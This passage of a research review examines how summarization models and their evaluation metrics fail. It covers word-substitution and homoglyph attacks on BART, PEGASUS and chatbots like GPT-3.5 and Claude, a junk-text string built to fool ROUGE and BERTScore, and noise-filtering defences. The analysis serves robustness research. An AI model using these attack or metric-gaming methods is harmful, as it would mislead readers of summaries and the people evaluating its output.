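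Using the same scale on both sides wouldn't solve the problem, because a summary is much shorter than its source. A translation is about as long as the original, so a changed word is a similar share of both. In Gigaword, one word is about 3% of the input but 11% of a nine-word headline. A summarizer that copies every substitute correctly can therefore seem to change more than the input did. In the fire story, changing "wildfire" to "bonfire" in DASum's summary lowers its ROUGE-1 by a sixth. Adding that drop to a source similarity of 0.96 gives 1.13, so the criterion would count a faithful summary as a successful attack. For summarization, the output score needs to compare the summary with the altered document, or with a new reference written for it.

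### High scores for strings that aren't summaries

ROUGE and BERTScore can also give good scores to bad text. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system for CNN/DailyMail that outputs disjointed text instead of real summaries. A small model predicts which words of the article will appear in the reference, and a simple rule strings them together in fragments of at least two or three consecutive words, ignoring grammar. One output about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew."

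To fool BERTScore as well, they used a genetic algorithm to find a long string of punctuation and control codes whose BERT embedding is close to that of almost any sentence. They put this string before the fragments and made it longer than BERT's 512-token limit, so that BERT processes none of them.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 88.62 |
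| Codes and fragments of three or more words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 87.80 |
| Codes and fragments of two or more words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 87.80 |

The fragments beat BART by up to 4 ROUGE-1 points. A single period scores well only on BERTScore, where it averages about 89.2, higher than every summarizer Mu and Lim compared.

Ordinary summarizers don't produce such strings, and Mu and Lim accept that their attack doesn't make existing systems less useful, since most developers train for the probability of the reference and not for ROUGE. But the results show that the scores are only loosely tied to quality. If a string of fragments can score 4 points higher than BART, a 4-point change isn't enough evidence on its own that quality has changed.

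BERTScore values for the same model also vary between papers. SummAttacker lowered BART's BERTScore by 1.39 points, rather than 0.75, if the drop is measured from the clean score of 88.62 that Mu and Lim report. The 0.64-point difference between the baselines is almost as large as the smaller estimate of the drop.

Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, tested whether the metrics give a lower score when the summary itself is corrupted. They corrupted a small T5 model's summaries of British companies' annual reports at regular intervals, making about one change in every ten tokens, and counted how often the intact summary scored strictly higher than the corrupted one.

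| Metric | Words dropped | Adjacent words swapped | Words replaced by BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 82.6% | 0% | 98.2% |
| ROUGE-2 | 95.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| BERTScore | 60.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |

ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so rearranging the words in a summary never changes its score. BERTScore was higher for the intact summary than for the altered one only slightly more than half the time. The small drops in BERTScore under SummAttacker are therefore poor evidence that the summaries stayed good.

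ROUGE-2 does extremely well in this test, which favors it. The reference summaries are passages copied from the reports, and the system also extracts passages, so an intact summary can match long stretches of the reference exactly. A headline writer has many more ways to say the same thing. The last column shows the bonfire problem again. Substituting a word from BERT nearly always lowers the ROUGE score, and the score doesn't show whether the new word was wrong or just different.

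### Errors on any reading

Despite these objections, "gop", "california" and "barris" are still errors. A reader can see this from the altered sentence and some general knowledge, without the reference, the original input or a similarity score. Even if "party" is a poor substitute for "government", the altered sentence cannot be read to mean that Obama is campaigning for Republican policies. Chen and colleagues trace that error to word associations in the training data. Their examples show that changing one word can make a summarizer write something false.

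Chen and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate failures and don't report what share of the lower-scoring summaries were false, so the examples don't establish how often this happens. The experiment needed to measure it is modest. Raters would check each summary against the exact text that the model received and count the false statements, for the original and altered versions of the same documents, without knowing which versions were altered. The originals are needed because summarizers invent facts on clean input too, and only the increase would be due to the attack.

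## Noise: misspellings, stray code, web addresses and unrelated sentences

Misspellings leave less doubt than substituted words about whether the meaning has changed. Any reader can tell that "confecence" in a report about European ministers means "conference", so the original reference summary is still a fair standard for judging the output. When Chen and colleagues made this one change, BART's summary went from "eu mediterranean nations meet for first-ever conference on cooperation" to "eu mediterranean ministers meet in greece under heavy security", even though the word "Greece" does not appear in the input.

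### How a misspelling breaks a token

BART splits text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. This method builds its vocabulary from a large body of text, starting with single characters. It merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new token, then repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

"Conference" is common enough to be one token, and the model learned its embedding from thousands of sentences. "Confecence" has no token, so it might be split into "conf", "ec" and "ence". The model learned the embeddings of these pieces from other words. It never looks up the embedding of "conference", so the encoder has to infer the word from the surrounding text. An attacker can cause the same kind of split with a homoglyph, a character that looks like the right one but has a different Unicode value.

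Some typing errors produce another real word, such as "lick" for "lack". The word then stays whole but has the wrong embedding, so the error is more like a bad synonym substitution.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes both models that read pieces of words and models that read single characters as highly sensitive to spelling mistakes. Using smaller units therefore doesn't remove the problem.

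### A table of real errors

To test models on mistakes that people actually make, Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected corrections from Wikipedia edit histories and from texts by language learners. From these they built a table of known misspellings for each language. They then replaced every word in a text that had an entry, choosing at random when there were several misspellings. The French table covers 65,156 words, the Czech one 6,036 and the German one 1,344, though the German table still changed 40% of the words in the test set.

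Nematus, a recurrent translation system that used byte-pair encoding, fell from 34.2 to 10.7 BLEU when it translated German with natural errors. A model that built its word vectors from characters fell from 34.8 to 14.0. Artificial errors did more harm, partly because they affected more of the words. Nematus scored 0.6 when every word contained one keyboard typo.

Chen and colleagues used this table for their noise test on Gigaword because they had no summarization test set with natural errors. Gigaword is in English, but the 2017 paper and its data repository, *Scripts and noise data for Belinkov & Bisk*, list source texts only for French, German and Czech. The printed example has English misspellings, so Chen and colleagues must have had an English list, but they don't explain where it came from.

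They chose a percentage of the words in each test input and replaced those that had a misspelling listed in the table. Some words have no listed misspelling, so the share of words that change is lower than the chosen share. Karpukhin and colleagues report both figures for their translation tests. Chen and colleagues give one percentage and don't specify which it is.

### What misspellings cost on Gigaword

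Chen and colleagues tested BART, SSTIA and DASum with up to about 35% of tokens changed. They report that scores fell significantly on all metrics for BART and SSTIA, and fell least for DASum, whose training included natural errors. They graph the ROUGE-L results but don't provide a table of values at each noise level.

The graph's scale is labeled from 28 to 36, and BART's published score on clean Gigaword inputs is 35.65. If the lowest point on the graph is near 28, the heaviest noise lowered BART's score by roughly 8 points, or a little over a fifth.

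Misspelling 35% of a 30-word input changes about ten words. Replacing one word chosen by SummAttacker lowered BART's ROUGE-L by 3.1 points, and ten misspellings lowered it perhaps two and a half times as much. The attack was therefore about four times as harmful per changed word. This is consistent with random errors falling mostly on words that don't matter to the headline. But SummAttacker's figure also includes the points a summarizer loses by copying a substitute correctly, so the real gap may be smaller.

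Chen and colleagues print an example that is much more garbled than the "confecence" sentence. It begins "overcrowding and lick of illumination at exit popints at konkola stadiom" and then reports a stampede that resulted in the "dieth" of a number of "sokker fun". At least ten of the 38 tokens shown are wrong. SSTIA summarized the clean sentence as "overcrowding blamed for stampede in zambia" and the misspelled one as "## zambian soccer fans injured in stampede", where "##" is Gigaword's placeholder for a number.

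SSTIA recovered "soccer fans" from "sokker fun" but turned the deaths into injuries, so the second headline is false whatever its score. Its ROUGE-1 also falls from 50 to 25 if the scorer ignores the placeholder, partly because the reference is about the causes of the stampede and the new headline is about the victims.

BART lost about a fifth of its score, much less than the 69% Nematus lost at a similar level of noise, but the two figures come from different models, tasks and metrics. Unlike a translation, a headline can leave out most of the source's words. BLEU also counts matching runs of up to four words, so one wrong word spoils several matches.

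Belinkov and Bisk tested whether a spell checker would solve the problem. They used Google's then-current translation service and spell checker, and accepted the first suggestion for every mistake the checker found.

| Language translated | Clean BLEU | With natural errors | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

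Spell checking recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, and it made the Czech translations slightly worse. A checker that checks each word separately would also miss "lick", "fun" and "coop" (for "cup") in the stampede story, because all three are real words. A checker from 2026 would probably do better, since it could use the whole sentence.

### Off-topic sentences

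Noise can also be whole passages that don't belong in the document, such as an advertisement that a program extracted along with a news story. The original words are all intact, so the summarizer only has to ignore the added text.

Fan, Yu and Wang (2018) ran an early test of inserting unrelated sentences in *Robust Neural Abstractive Summarization Systems and Evaluation against Adversarial Information*. They inserted one to four sentences from sports articles at random places in each of 5,000 CNN/DailyMail news articles. They did the same with 5,000 New York Times articles about government, using sentences about sports, the arts and technology. They kept any sentence with a pronoun among its first five words together with the sentence before it, so that readers could still tell what the pronoun referred to.

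The example article reports that David Collenette, Canada's defense minister, has resigned. Three sentences about baseball are mixed in, two of them at the start. A recurrent model with attention wrote a summary only about the baseball player Joe DiMaggio. The pointer-generator model from *Get To The Point*, which can copy words from its input, merged the two stories. Its summary begins with DiMaggio and Ted Williams, then adds that "he will be replaced by human resources minister, Doug Young".

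Fan and colleagues attribute such errors partly to lead bias, a summarizer's tendency to draw on the first sentences of a document. This works for news, where the main facts come first, but fails when something else is at the top. The example is an unusually bad case, however. A sentence inserted at random into a 30-sentence article has only one chance in 31 of coming first, so most of the test articles must have kept their own openings.

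Both older models still scored lower on ROUGE-L and METEOR as the number of inserted sentences rose, which Fan and colleagues show in graphs without listing the values. Their own model was less affected. It first writes out who did what to whom in the article's main events, then writes the summary from these statements and the article. On clean New York Times articles, the pointer-generator had a slightly higher ROUGE-L than the new model, 38.85 against 38.47, so the new model's advantage on altered articles doesn't come from being better in general.

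### Code, emoji, web addresses and random sentences

Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, ran a much larger test on PEGASUS. They inserted four kinds of material between the sentences of a document, each at random positions:

- lines from Python programs
- emoji
- web addresses
- random sentences from C4, a large collection of web text

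Krishna and colleagues measured noise as a share of all tokens after insertion, and tested 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. At 50%, a document contains as much noise as original text. They fine-tuned models with 50, 200 and 500 million parameters separately on each of four datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum (chat conversations) and Reddit TIFU (long posts about the writer's own blunders).

Summary quality fell almost steadily as noise increased. The next table shows the drop in ROUGE-1 at 50% noise, calculated from the published scores. Each cell lists the drops for the small, medium and large models, in that order.

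| Dataset | Clean ROUGE-1 | Code | Emoji | Random sentences | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 43.4 / 47.0 / 48.9 | 11.8 / 8.3 / 1.4 | 11.6 / 7.0 / 1.1 | 11.0 / 10.5 / 6.3 | 6.9 / 9.5 / 1.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.5 / 45.7 / 46.2 | 7.8 / 7.2 / 4.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 1.6 / 1.4 | 2.3 / 2.1 / 1.3 |
| SAMSum | 50.6 / 51.7 / 53.5 | 5.8 / 3.4 / 3.3 | 1.3 / 1.0 / 0.2 | 10.8 / 8.9 / 11.3 | 4.1 / 3.4 / 3.0 |
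| Reddit TIFU | 24.1 / 26.7 / 27.5 | 6.1 / 8.0 / 7.1 | 3.8 / 6.7 / 4.9 | 2.9 / 4.7 / 6.0 | 3.0 / 2.5 / 2.9 |

The largest loss is 11.8 points, for the small model on XSum articles with code, which the paper rounds to 12 in its headline figure. The average loss is smallest on CNN/DailyMail, at 2.6 points, compared with 7.2 on XSum. Code is the only kind of noise that lowered scores much on CNN/DailyMail.

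Krishna and colleagues don't explain why noise harms summaries so little on CNN/DailyMail. One likely reason is that the dataset's summaries are several sentences long and stay close to the article's wording. A model can write them largely by copying suitable sentences from the article, and the inserted noise leaves those sentences intact. XSum summaries, by contrast, must condense the whole article into one sentence.

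Emoji and web addresses generally did less harm than code and random sentences. Both occur in the training documents, so the models may have learned to skip them.

Random sentences did the most damage on SAMSum, where scores fell by about 10 points on average. But when half of a conversation consists of unrelated but readable sentences, a summary that mentions some of them may fairly summarize the text the model received. The same objection applies to some of SummAttacker's substitutions. Stray code and web addresses are safer tests, because hardly anyone would want them in a summary.

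The losses from noise look small next to those from word substitution. BART lost 7.7 points of ROUGE-1 when SummAttacker changed 5% of the tokens in CNN/DailyMail articles. The large PEGASUS model, similar in size, lost between 0.3 and 4.0 points when half of its input was noise. Removing or altering the right words evidently does more damage than surrounding them with noise. The articles were different, though, because Krishna and colleagues kept only documents that would still fit into the model after they had added the noise, and 25.6% of the CNN/DailyMail articles did.

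The experiments used shorter articles because inserted noise would push the final sentences of a longer article past the model's input limit. The measured drop in quality would then combine the effects of noise and missing text. Real systems do cut off long inputs, so noise in a long document could reduce summary quality more than the table indicates.

### Does a larger model help?

Krishna and colleagues conclude that larger models are not generally less susceptible to noise, and that scaling up may not solve the problem. The SAMSum and Reddit results support this. On SAMSum, the large model lost more to random sentences than either of the smaller ones, and on Reddit, the small model lost the least on average.

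However, large models did better in the table than that conclusion suggests. The large model lost less than the small one in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and noise. Its average loss was 3.5 points, against 5.7 for the small model and 5.3 for the middle one. On XSum, inserted code lowered the large model's score by 1.4 points and the small model's by 11.8. The results suggest that size usually helped but gave no protection against some kinds of noise. Krishna and colleagues ran each experiment once, with one random placement of the noise, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

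Even the largest of these models is very small by 2026 standards, so the trend across three sizes of PEGASUS can't show how a language model hundreds of times larger would behave.

### Stock summaries

Noise sometimes made the models write a summary that had nothing to do with the document. Krishna and colleagues counted the most frequent outputs of the middle-sized model at 50% code noise:

| Dataset | Output | With noise | Without noise |
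|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | a single period | 145 | 1 |
| XSum | "A chronology of key events:" | 108 | 0 |
| XSum | "All images are copyrighted." | 62 | 7 |
| Reddit TIFU | a single colon | 230 | 0 |
| Reddit TIFU | two asterisks | 68 | 2 |
| Reddit TIFU | "i'm an idiot." | 15 | 22 |

In XSum's training data, 39 articles had the reference summary "All images are copyrighted.", evidently because someone collected the wrong line from the web page. Krishna and colleagues suggest that noise can make the model behave like a language model with no document, writing whatever was frequent in training. They found no such pattern in the models trained on CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum.

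The five most frequent of these outputs account for 329 of the noisy XSum summaries. Krishna and colleagues kept 7,516 articles in the XSum test set, and if the validation set they used for this count was about as large, roughly 4% of the summaries were stock phrases or punctuation. Such a summary scores close to zero instead of 47, so together they would lower the average by about 2 points, a quarter of the 8.3 points lost. On Reddit TIFU, the same calculation gives about 12% of the summaries and 3 of the 8 points lost. Most of the loss therefore comes from summaries that are still about the document but are worse.

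A typical example is a report that British industrial and construction output had fallen. Given the clean article, the model wrote that activity in both sectors had slowed in February. After Krishna and colleagues inserted six web addresses, it wrote "Here are some of the highlights from the latest economic data for the UK", which isn't false but contains none of the news.

### Corrupted encoder states or a distracted decoder

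Noise can damage a summary at two points in the network. The encoder mixes information from all positions, so nearby code may change the vector for a clean word, an effect Krishna and colleagues call corruption. The decoder may also attend to the vectors of the noisy tokens themselves, which they call distraction.

They separated the two effects with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a process to find out what it contributes. They ran the encoder on the noisy document as usual, then deleted the vectors at the noisy positions and let the decoder write a summary from those that remained. The decoder can't attend to noise under these conditions, but the clean words still have the vectors that the encoder computed with noise around them. With $s$ for the ROUGE score, the total loss splits into two parts:

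$$s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}} = \underbrace{(s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{ablated}})}_{\text{corruption}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{ablated}} - s_{\text{noisy}})}_{\text{distraction}}$$

If the clean document scored 47, the noisy one 39 and the ablated version 43, each effect would account for 4 points.

In most cases, deleting the vectors recovered part of the loss, with the largest gains on XSum and SAMSum, so both effects contribute. On CNN/DailyMail, deletion did not help with any kind of noise, which suggests that corruption was the cause there. Deletion lowered the scores further for Reddit posts with web addresses or random sentences.

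That last result would be odd if the noisy vectors contained only noise, and Krishna and colleagues infer that they were useful to the decoder. The encoder can move information between positions, so it may have stored information about the rest of the post there. Alternatively, the ablation itself may do harm. The decoder was never trained on encoder output with gaps, so some of the corruption measured by the formula may result from removing the vectors.

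Direct measurements of word vectors also support the corruption explanation. When code was added to XSum articles, the vectors of the clean words moved away from the region that clean news text normally occupies. Krishna and colleagues found similar shifts, of varying size, for other datasets and kinds of noise.

### Finding the noise and deleting it

The proposed repair removes suspicious sentences before the model writes its summary. It doesn't need any examples of noise or any further training. For each sentence, it averages the encoder's final vectors into a single vector $z$ and measures how far $z$ lies from ordinary sentences, using the Mahalanobis distance:

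$$\text{MD}_{\text{in}}(z) = (z - \mu)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the sentence vectors from the model's training data, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which measures how much the vectors vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where normal sentences vary little.

This distance alone would also flag legitimate sentences that are merely unusual. The method therefore computes a second distance, $\text{MD}_0$, with a mean and covariance fitted to sentences from C4, and subtracts it:

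$$S(z) = \text{MD}_{\text{in}}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

The result is the relative Mahalanobis distance. A positive score means the sentence is closer to general web text than to the documents the model was trained to summarize.

Suppose the vectors had one dimension, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 for news sentences, and an average of 2 and a variance of 4 for web text. A sentence at 3 would score $3^2/1 - 1^2/4 = 8.75$ and look like noise. A sentence at 0.5 would score $0.25 - 0.56 = -0.31$ and look like news.

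Krishna and colleagues compared this with simpler detectors on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation of noisy from clean tokens. The sentence scores reached 89 for code, 83 for emoji and 91 for both random sentences and web addresses. A detector based on the probability that the small language model GPT-2 assigned to each sentence reached only 55 for emoji and 62 for web addresses.

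The filter deletes every sentence that scores above the 99th percentile of sentences in clean documents, so it removes about 1% of the sentences from a clean document. It probably removes more clean sentences from a noisy document, because noise also raises the scores of the clean text around it. The encoder then has to run again on the shortened document, because the ablation showed that the old vectors are corrupted.

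The next table shows the share of lost quality that the filter restored at 50% noise, calculated from the averages over the three model sizes. Quality is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. A negative value means filtering made the summaries worse.

| Dataset | Code | Emoji | Random sentences | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 60% | 90% | 66% | 81% |
| SAMSum | 74% | −19% | 71% | 81% |
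| Reddit TIFU | 50% | 42% | 74% | 35% |
| CNN/DailyMail | −8% | 19% | 19% | 31% |

The filter restored more than half of the loss in 9 of the 16 cases, including code in Reddit posts, where it restored 50.4%. The negative value for emoji in SAMSum matters little because the loss there was only 0.6 points. The failure on CNN/DailyMail articles with code is more serious. After filtering, the small model's ROUGE-1 fell from 36.7 to 33.6 and the middle model's from 38.5 to 36.7, while the large model's rose by 1.2 points.

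The filter's results depend heavily on the threshold. Krishna and colleagues tried six rules, and a fixed cutoff of zero deleted so much good text that it often did more harm than the noise. Filtering usually lowered quality when fewer than about 70% of the deleted tokens were noise, even if it caught nearly all of the noise. A summarizer can often ignore a stray line of code, but it can't report a fact from a sentence the filter has deleted. This may be why the filter does so badly on CNN/DailyMail, where the models already handled most of the noise and had little to gain.

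The test also favored the method in one respect, because two of the four kinds of noise, the random sentences and the web addresses, came from C4, as did the text that defines the background distance. Although the filter learned from no noisy documents, the method already had a good model of the source of that noise. Its success with code and emoji on XSum is better evidence that it can handle unexpected noise.

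Off-topic sentences like those Fan and colleagues used would be harder to catch. A sentence from a sports story in the same newspaper resembles the model's training data, so it would get a low score. A filter that deletes whole sentences is unsuitable for misspellings because it would remove the misspelled facts along with the errors.

### Transcribed speech

All of these experiments used artificial noise. More recent studies of transcribed speech come closer to practice, and most of them concern large language models. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, used a speech program to read dialogues aloud, added echo and office sounds of increasing loudness, and transcribed the recordings with Whisper, a speech recognition model. With the original text, this gave seven versions of each dialogue, in which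 the word error rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. (The word error rate counts inserted, missing and wrong words relative to the correct transcript.)

Shapira and colleagues then had four language models summarize each version of the transcripts, and also tested them on question answering and on labeling the purpose of each utterance. They measured each model's tolerance for noise as the lowest error rate at which it scored significantly worse than on the correct transcript, and found that the models tolerated some noise. GPT-4o-mini wrote the best summaries when there was little noise, but the other models overtook it as the noise increased, so a ranking on clean text may not hold for poor recordings. The researchers also corrected one class of words at a time. Correcting names usually helped most across the tasks, while correcting verbs helped surprisingly little.

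*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing conversations from distant microphones, reports more encouraging results. A language model's meeting summaries scored almost the same whichever competing system had produced the transcript. The review concludes that such models are remarkably good at recovering from transcription errors, and that summarization is therefore a poor way to judge transcript quality.

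The scores may have missed the damage, though. Of the review's metrics, only G-Eval, which uses a language model as the judge, correlated even moderately with the number of errors. A result in *SAUCE* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible. When conversations contained both transcription and translation errors, a score for how much of the content GPT-4o's summaries covered fell by nearly half, but two older metrics, which check whether a summary's statements follow from the source, showed no significant change.

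According to *SAUCE*, GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries when the input contained errors. A generic summary makes few claims, so it passes a test for false statements while leaving out much of what people said. PEGASUS's sentence about "highlights from the latest economic data" would also pass. The two studies used different conversations, and the input in *SAUCE* had translation errors as well as transcription errors, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a test on noisy input that measures only accuracy can't show that a model copes with noise.

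### Scanned documents

In scanned documents, the errors come from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text. *DocSum* (2024) describes a summarizer that handled moderate errors better after extra pretraining on OCR text. It still produced incoherent summaries when the text was badly degraded, and in one case garbled characters from the scan appeared in the summary.

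Evidence on newer language models comes mainly from question answering. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) tested several models on raw and corrected versions of the same scanned paragraphs in English, French and German. All of them did worse on the raw text, especially in German, where the text recognition had been least accurate. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell more than the other scores. These losses can't be applied directly to summarization, because a single misread letter in a name prevents an exact match, whereas a summary may not need the name.

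## Whether large language models resist the same changes

*Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) tested six models on the same kinds of changes to news articles. GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro nearly always kept an article's opening in their summaries when that opening contained a typing error or a replaced word, while BART, T5 and PEGASUS usually dropped it. The three chatbots did much worse when some of the letters came from another alphabet. The gap between the older models and the chatbots is probably real, but several of the paper's numbers are hard to trust.

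### An attack on the opening sentences

Summarizers rely on a document's first sentences, a tendency called lead bias, so an attacker knows where to make changes. When the input contains several documents, models also tend to favor the earlier ones. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore altered only the first two or three sentences of the first document in each set.

Thota and Nilizadeh used two datasets. Multi-News pairs each group of articles about the same event with a summary from the website Newser. Multi-XScience groups abstracts of scientific papers, and the task is to write a related-work section. Each input had two or three documents and about 1,024 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned BART-large, T5-small and PEGASUS-large on 2,000 examples from each dataset, but queried the chatbots without fine-tuning them.

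To find important words in the opening, they used TF-IDF, which in its usual form gives word $w$ in document $d$ the weight

$$\text{tf-idf}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \times \log \frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $\text{tf}(w, d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a surname that occurs once in this document and in ten documents overall gets a weight of $\log 100$, or 4.6. The word "the" occurs in every document and gets zero.

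The attack then keeps only the important words that also appear in the summary of the unaltered text. This step replaces the attention weights that SummAttacker uses. The attack is black-box because it needs only the model's output.

Thota and Nilizadeh made eleven kinds of changes. They inserted, deleted or swapped letters in the chosen words, or replaced letters with homoglyphs. They also deleted whole words, replaced them with synonyms or rewrote them in homoglyphs. Finally, they paraphrased the opening sentences, rewrote them in homoglyphs, moved one of them to the end of its document, or moved the first document after the others.

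The attack was meant to make the model leave out the opening. Thota and Nilizadeh imagine someone who plants a false story and doesn't want it to appear in the summaries that fact-checkers read. One of their examples is a report that residents of Samara, a host city of the football World Cup, were asked to shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans. After a Greek letter replaced the "v" in "save", the summary was accurate but covered only the water company's increased supplies, leaving out the request to shower in pairs.

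They measured success by checking whether each summary still contained the altered opening:

$$\text{inclusion} = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of document sets, and $m_i$ is 1 if the altered sentences are missing from summary $i$ and 0 if they are present.

### The results on Multi-News

The table shows the percentage of summaries that contained the opening sentences.

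| Model | Unaltered | Letter deleted | Synonyms | Whole words in homoglyphs | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 87.4 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| T5-small | 82.6 | 20.5 | 43.6 | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| PEGASUS-large | 82.7 | 24.4 | 38.6 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 87.3 | 36.6 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 91.5 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 64.7 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 32.9 | 75.8 |

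Replacing words with synonyms lowered BART's rate by 51 points but lowered GPT-3.5's by only 5 and Claude's by 1. Inserting, deleting or swapping letters lowered the chatbots' rates by at most 2.1 points. With 2,000 inputs, a difference of about 1 point could be due to chance.

Deleting a word did more harm than replacing it, lowering GPT-3.5's rate to 78.5%, Claude's to 80.1% and Gemini's to 76.0%. In the paper's example, the deletion leaves the phrase "brought into for a hearing", and a summarizer might reasonably skip a sentence with a missing word.

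The pattern was similar on Multi-XScience. Synonyms lowered BART's rate from 73.3% to 31.1% and GPT-3.5's from 90.2% to 84.1%. Whole-word homoglyphs lowered the rate to 57.9% for GPT-3.5, 70.3% for Claude and 40.4% for Gemini.

Changing the order had the largest effect on the chatbots. When the opening sentence of a Multi-News document was moved to the end of that document, GPT-3.5 included it in its summary 28.7% of the time, Claude 34.6% and Gemini 16.4%. When the whole first document was moved to the end of the input, the rates were 21.7%, 19.0% and 11.9%. The chatbots evidently have a strong lead bias too, even though they handle small errors well.

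A lower rate after reordering may not mean a worse summary, though. The articles in a Multi-News set cover the same event, so after the first article is moved, another article's opening may report the same main fact. A human editor would also treat a sentence's position as a clue to its importance.

### Why homoglyphs are harder than typing errors

A typing error or a homoglyph can change a single letter and split a word into unusual tokens. After a typing error, the tokens are still pieces of English words in roughly the right order. Large language models also learn from large amounts of web text full of misspellings, where the surrounding words usually make the intended word clear, so they have many chances to learn what a misspelled word stands for.

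A homoglyph puts a letter from another alphabet, such as the Greek nu in the Samara story's "save", among those pieces. Some tokenizers represent such a letter as two bytes. Others have no entry for it and replace it with a general marker for unknown text, which erases the letter's identity.

Words that mix alphabets are rare in ordinary writing, so a model has fewer chances to learn what they stand for. This would explain why the chatbots handled typing errors so much better than homoglyphs, though Thota and Nilizadeh didn't test the explanation. Human readers, by contrast, usually notice a typing error but may never notice a homoglyph.

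The two kinds of changes probably also differed in size. In the sample code on the project's web page, Robustsumm's *Attacks Against Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, the functions for typing errors change one place in a word, while the homoglyph function replaces every letter that has a listed look-alike. In "conference", it replaces eight of the ten letters. The paper describes replacing one character at a time in some tests and whole words in others, so it isn't certain which version produced which result.

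The single-character test is the closer comparison if it changed only one letter. It lowered the rates on Multi-News by 4 to 12 points, to 80.9% for GPT-3.5, 87.2% for Claude and 82.9% for Gemini, compared with a loss of at most 2 points for typing errors. However, one printed example of this change replaces the capital "W" in the surname Weier with a lowercase "w", which is not a homoglyph.

Homoglyphs are easy to remove from English text, because a program can use a table to replace each foreign letter with the Latin letter it resembles before the summarizer runs. This would also garble Greek or Russian words unless the program changed only words that mix alphabets.

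### How the sentences were matched

A synonym test should preserve meaning, but the paper's example changes it. The original sentence reports that Anissa Weier is brought into court for a hearing, and the altered version has her brought in "for a listening". The two words are synonyms only when "hearing" means perceiving sound. Chiang and Lee found the same wrong-sense error in most dictionary substitutions. A model that leaves out the altered sentence is leaving out one that doesn't make sense, so BART's fall to 36.2% may be weak evidence of how it handles real synonyms.

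If the printed example is typical, paraphrases are a fairer test than synonym substitution, since "Last month, Anissa Weier was taken to court for a hearing" means the same as the original. The chatbots kept between 76% and 88% of the paraphrased Multi-News openings and the older models kept at most 27%, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the bad synonyms.

The result depends on how Thota and Nilizadeh decided that a sentence was present, which they don't explain. They can't have required an exact match, because 92.7% of GPT-3.5's summaries of unaltered text passed the test, and a chatbot seldom copies whole sentences. They confirmed lead bias by using cosine similarity to compare summaries with parts of the documents, as Robustsumm's *Framework of Adversarial Perturbations* also describes. They may have used cosine similarity here too, but they don't say so.

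Because the formula compares the summary with the altered sentence, it could penalize a model for correcting an error. Suppose the altered sentence contains "Wieer" and the summary contains the correct "Weier". The summary keeps the fact but matches the altered sentence less closely than if the model had copied the mistake. Under a strict matching rule, the correction would count as an omission.

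This problem with the rule can't have affected the chatbots' results on typing errors much, because their rates hardly fell. It would also have penalized the models that correct errors most often. If those are the chatbots, a better rule would widen the gap between them and BART.

The homoglyph results are less reliable. If the comparison used embeddings from a language model, the homoglyphs would have broken up the words there too, and a summary in normal letters might no longer have matched the altered text. Claude's results suggest that this problem was limited, because Claude still passed 67.5% of the time when Thota and Nilizadeh rewrote whole opening sentences in homoglyphs. Either the comparison worked despite many of the strange letters, or Claude copied them into its summaries. The paper's flow chart also includes a step that exchanges altered sentences for "actual sentences". This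 might mean that the comparison used the original wording, but the text doesn't explain the step.

For BART, one of the older models, deleting a letter in key words lowered the rate to 17.4%, slightly below the 20.2% in the table for moving an opening sentence to the end. On Gigaword, misspelling about a third of the words lowered BART's ROUGE-L score by only about a fifth. The tests differ, and a model can drop a sentence without losing many matching words, but the large effect of a missing letter is still surprising.

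There are smaller inconsistencies too:

- With 2,000 document sets and a yes-or-no result for each, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.05. GPT-3.5's 87.34% with synonyms would be 1,746.8 sets. Some sets may have dropped out, or the figures may be averages of several runs, but the paper mentions neither.
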